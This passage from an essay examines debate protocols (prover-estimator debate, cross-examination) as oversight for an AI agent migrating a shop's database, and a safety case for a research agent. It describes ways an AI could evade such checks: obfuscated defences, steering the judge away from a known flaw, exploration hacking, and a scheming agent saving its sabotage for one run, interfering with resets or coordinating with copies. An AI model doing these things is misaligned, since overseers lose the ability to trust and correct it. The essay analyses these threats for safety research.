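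Rejection by default steers the agent towards actions with short justifications, and sometimes the shop would want that. For example, the agent could first route all 200 programs through one shared piece of code, so that a single check covers them all. But some useful actions can't be justified briefly, such as an urgent repair to an old system that nobody fully understands, and the agent would learn to avoid them. Doing nothing may also need a long defence, for instance if the old table is about to fill the disk. The rule therefore works only if designers name a fallback that passes without a debate, and that fallback is not always safe.

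A commenter on MONA proposed a related rule, that people should mark down steps they can't follow. This would penalise a script whose purpose nobody can explain, but the agent would also lose any discovery as baffling as AlphaGo's 37th move. The rule is less effective against an obfuscated defence, because a person can follow each of the 200 claims. People would also have to mark down long defences, which brings back the preference for the index.

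### Pleading ignorance

If an action fails whenever the debate over it is unresolved, a critic can win by keeping every debate unresolved. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues suggest a rule that would make this harder. The judge should reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. In their example of a debate about where to go on holiday, one side may claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The other side defeats this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks nothing about Alaska offsets.

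They make the idea more exact with a game. Suppose a debate has room for 100 moves, and one debater claims that the game will last too long to decide. The two then play it out, with that debater trying to delay and the opponent trying to win quickly. If the opponent wins within 100 moves, the claim fails. Very long lines of play do not by themselves justify the claim, because they may not affect who wins. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although people have constructed artificial ones that last more than $10^{47}$.

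In the migration debate, the critic would plead that ten checks can't settle whether 200 programs will work, and the defender would have ten checks to refute the plea. If all the programs read orders through the same piece of code, the defender can win by pointing to that code. It can also win by showing that the script leaves the old table in use, because then the script's safety doesn't depend on the 200 programs. If the defender finds no such shortcut, the plea stands.

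The judge then knows whether the critic's failure to find a fault counts as evidence. After a justified plea, the judge still doesn't know whether this migration is sound, so designers have to choose a reward for unresolved actions. The rule also assumes a strong defender. A weak one might overlook the shared code, which would lead the judge to believe that a simple question can't be settled.

Irving and colleagues also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever know anything. Designers would notice if critics pleaded ignorance in almost every debate, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which a critic can't win by pointing out that the defender should have admitted ignorance.

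### Questioning an earlier copy

The dishonest physics debater's trick of changing what a word means would also work in a debate about the migration. Suppose the defender claims that "the orders table" holds every customer's current orders, which is true of the old table. Two statements later, it claims that the website will read from "the orders table", which is true of the new one. The judge may conclude that the website will show current orders, although neither claim supports this.

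Cross-examination, the rule that let a debater in the physics debates question an earlier copy of its opponent, exposes the defender's switch. The critic asks a copy saved just after the first claim which table it meant. If the copy names the old table, the critic can show the judge that the two claims are about different things. A saved copy of a language model needs only the same weights and the text up to that point, so cross-examination adds a few hundred tokens. But the defender might learn to make even its first statement vague.

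In debates over actions, the critic could also question a copy of the acting agent from an earlier step. The critic could ask a copy saved when the agent wrote the trigger whether the agent had thought about cancellations. That copy would not yet have any reason to pretend that it had.

Debaters who have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other could settle even more than the problems in PSPACE. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But when debaters have limited computing power, cross-examination may not expose an obfuscated defence. Such a defence of the migration can use every word consistently, and if the critic asks a saved copy which of the 200 claims is false, the copy can truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

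A 2024 post on the mathematics of debate suggested also using fresh copies to test whether the defender could have found an error. In the example with the number $N$, the critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the defender to factor the product. The critic knows the factors, so it can tell whether the copy is able to find them. For the migration, the critic could plant an incompatibility in a copy of the shop's system and see whether the defender notices it. A defender that misses planted faults can't give much assurance about the real ones. A commenter objected that the copy could claim not to know the answer. The reply conceded that this counts against the defender only if the test problem and the original are about equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to state that condition formally.

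### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscation works only if the debate covers a small part of a large argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, that removes this condition. The defender must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the critic points to a wrong step. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win, and the judge reads very little.

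The drawback is the length of the argument. For a software change, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That might be reasonable for the one command that switches 200 programs to the new table, but not for every command in a long task. Such documentation is also impossible when the agent relies on experience that it can't spell out in steps.

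### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short debate but gives the critic an easier job. The critic no longer has to find the fault, only to say how likely each claim is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it for yes-or-no questions. For an action, the question would be whether the action is acceptable, the defender would be the prover, and the critic would be the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

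1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover declares this probability too low, about right or too high. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it, using the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
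5. After $d$ rounds of splitting, the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

In earlier forms of debate, the critic chose which subclaim to pursue. Here the prover chooses, because it has to show that the estimator is wrong somewhere. In the round numbered $k$, counting down from $d$ to 0, the prover receives

$$\rho^{-k}\,s\,(m-\hat p)$$

and the estimator receives the negative of that. $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $s$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the prover called it too low, about right or too high. To find $m$, the protocol draws one combination of true and false subclaims at random, using the estimator's new probabilities. If the current claim would be true under that combination, $m$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The prover thus earns reward when the estimator contradicts itself and the prover foresaw the direction. In the last round, $m$ is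 the judge's decision.

The prover also receives an opening reward of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The number $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. When it is greater than 1, later rounds count for more, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the prover exposes it than it gained by lying.

### Four programs

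Suppose only four programs use the orders table, one each for invoices, stock, refunds and customer accounts. The migration is acceptable only if all four still work afterwards, and the judge has time to check only one. This argument has $\rho=4$ and needs one round of splitting, so the opening reward is $1/16$, or about 0.06. The defender always claims that the migration is acceptable.

| Migration | What the critic's probabilities express | Opening reward | Self-contradiction | Judge's check | Defender's average total |
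|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | All four programs will work | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Sound | Exactly one will fail, each equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flawed, and the defender doesn't know where | Exactly one will fail, each equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the defender knows where | Exactly one will fail, each equally likely | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The third row shows the obfuscated defence. The critic gives each program a 75% chance of working. The defender picks one and claims that 75% is too low. Three times out of four, the judge finds that the program works, and the defender gains $1-0.75=0.25$. Otherwise the program fails and the defender loses 0.75, so on average it gains nothing. The critic doesn't have to locate the fault. In an ordinary debate with the same single check, a critic that guessed would lose three times out of four.

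A critic can't safely use the same doubts against a sound migration. In the second row, any program the defender picks works, so the critic loses 0.25 instead of the 0.06 it would have lost by being honest.

The last row shows that a defender who knows the accounts program will fail can send the judge to the invoices and collect 0.25 every time, more than an honest defender earns for a sound migration. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate* asked what happens when the prover knows about a flaw and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same abilities. He thought a prover shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from an estimator that is a similar model and can read the prover's thoughts or context, but that this would fail if the prover were much stronger or very different. If the acting agent planted the flaw hours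 earlier, the assumption might hold only if the critic can read everything the agent wrote at the time.

### What the proof establishes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's average total. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is stable enough, receives at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover that answers correctly a fraction $a$ of the time, there is an estimator that holds the average down to

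$$\frac{a}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as the designers like if the estimator is large enough. A prover that always lies therefore earns almost nothing. The second result holds even for unstable arguments, so an unstable argument costs the honest prover its reward but doesn't help a liar.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training may not find one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, which requires the true answers, and nobody has those. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. Training can still go wrong, as it did in Guan and Hou's small experiment with a prover and an estimator.

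Both results are about averages over many debates, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't prove that the judge can tell who is right in any particular one. In the example with four programs, the defender scores either 0.25 or −0.75 in a debate about the flawed migration. Designers would need about 190 such debates before an average of 0.06 was two standard errors from zero, and with only four programs they would do better to check them all. An engineer deciding whether to run a single script can't average over thousands of proposals, as training can.

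A prover is rewarded for answering correctly, even when the correct answer is "this script is not acceptable". If an acting agent received the prover's total as its step reward, it could propose an unacceptable script, honestly call it unacceptable, and receive as much reward as for a good one. Designers would have to train the prover first and then reward the agent according to the prover's yes-or-no answer.

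### Would claims about the migration be stable?

An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If a conclusion needs every one of its $q$ subclaims, then $\rho=q$, because the critic can spread its doubt so that only one subclaim fails at a time. If any two of three findings are enough to support the conclusion, and all three are true, $\rho$ is only 1.5. The table compares the minimum average reward that the theorem guarantees an honest defender.

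| Argument for the migration | Rounds of splitting | $\rho$ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four programs must work | 1 | 4 | 0.063 |
| All 200 programs must work, with the list halved each round | 8 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 243 findings, with any two of three enough at every split | 5 | 1.5 | 0.088 |

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly with $\rho^d$, which is 256 for the 200 programs and about eight for the 243 findings. An ordinary debate in which the critic picks halves at random would also need about 256, so the new protocol gains nothing when every program matters. The estimator may also have to be very large. The upper bound on its size contains the factor $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. With two subclaims and $\eta$ at a tenth of the guaranteed reward, this factor is about 1.7 billion. With all 200 programs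 in one list, $2^{3q}$ alone would have 181 digits.

The defender would need evidence that still holds up if it contains a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find the bug can still ask for tests. In the shop, the agent could replay a month of orders through all 200 programs on a copy of the database, show that most of them read orders through shared code, and run one small branch on the new table for a week. If any two of these findings are enough and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, the conclusion is wrong at most 15% of the time, or 2.8% of the time if the errors are independent.

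It is doubtful that the two tests are independent here. The false claim concerned a program that merges duplicate accounts. If nobody merged any accounts during the month of the replay or the week of the trial, both tests would pass despite the false claim. The findings would be correct, but the rule that two of them are enough would be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed, for the 2025 version of the theory, that enough independent evidence always allows a stable argument. They list how to tell when evidence is independent as an open problem.

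The choice of action may matter more than the choice of tests. If the script keeps the old table for a month, the defender only has to show that someone would notice a broken program and could switch back, not that no program will break. Several alarms could each support that claim. If a command deletes the old table at once, nobody can switch back. The protocol may therefore suit reversible actions better than irreversible ones, for which a mistaken approval does the most damage.

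### Does this solve the problem?

Beth Barnes, whose work with Christiano had identified obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post. But she did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for debate, and she found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* somewhat misleading. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" and said he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to test for obfuscation.

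Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. To him, it seemed like real progress if obfuscation could no longer make false arguments win and could only keep honest ones from being rewarded. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way. She said a judge can avoid rewarding false arguments by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

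On this view, prover-estimator debate refines the rule "reject unless resolved". It improves on the simple rule by letting the defender win approval without settling every claim, provided the evidence has some redundancy. But the defender still gets almost no credit for a sound migration that depends on 200 separate facts.

Barnes gave two other reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument available. Second, a protocol might be able to tell when the debaters would easily have found a flaw if one existed, as a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible. A judge could then trust a long and fragile argument about the shop's programs if the critic knew the programs well enough to find a flaw easily and had found none.

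Three researchers who joined the paper have since found and corrected an error in how the first version's main theorem defined stability. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of its probability given the earlier ones. Li, Xun and colleagues proved a limit on how far new rules can reduce the number of checks, which suggests that the remaining burden of checking is not peculiar to this protocol.

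### A safety case for a research agent

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind when they sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Their AI research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for example for 12 hours at a time, then sends back a paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. Afterwards the developers reset the data centre.

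Most of the sketch is about true and false answers, but it also puts actions up for debate. While the agent works, debaters would argue over whether each step is the right next action for the research question, and developers would regularly retrain the agent on the results. The argument that the agent won't sabotage the research depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
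2. An agent that plays the game that well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Prover-estimator debate is supposed to protect the second claim from obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer when an argument is unstable, which makes it safe but not useful. That is acceptable for a question, since the developers can do without an answer. But an agent halfway through a migration has to do something next, and whatever reward the designers attach to "no answer" is again a default verdict. Buhl and colleagues also concede that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't punish a debater for using a term differently in different subclaims.

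The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If copies of one model play both sides, the critic might never object to how a script merges accounts. Rewards would level off, and training would look finished. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up high rewards. One idea is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further to see whether the prover's reward drops. Another is to sample many attempts from a trusted model to estimate how much reward exploration should have found. They say they don't currently know how to get robust guarantees.

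The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. The average run would contain only ten, but an agent that schemes could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take all 50 bad actions in the fifth. Resetting the data centre makes such coordination harder, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate with its other copies without communicating.

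The finished paper must pass a stricter check. A version of the model trained to find faults debates the paper $n$ times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This is the "reject unless resolved" rule again, and it has a similar drawback. If a sound paper passes each debate 90% of the time and the results are independent, it passes ten in a row only about 35% of the time. The check also misses any flaw that no debater can find, however many debates are run.

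The shop's live database doesn't meet the fourth claim, because one command can delete the orders. For settings like this, Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the agent carries any out. They expect this to reduce the harm but not to complete the argument. They also judge that the whole safety case is not strong with current techniques, even in its tolerant setting.
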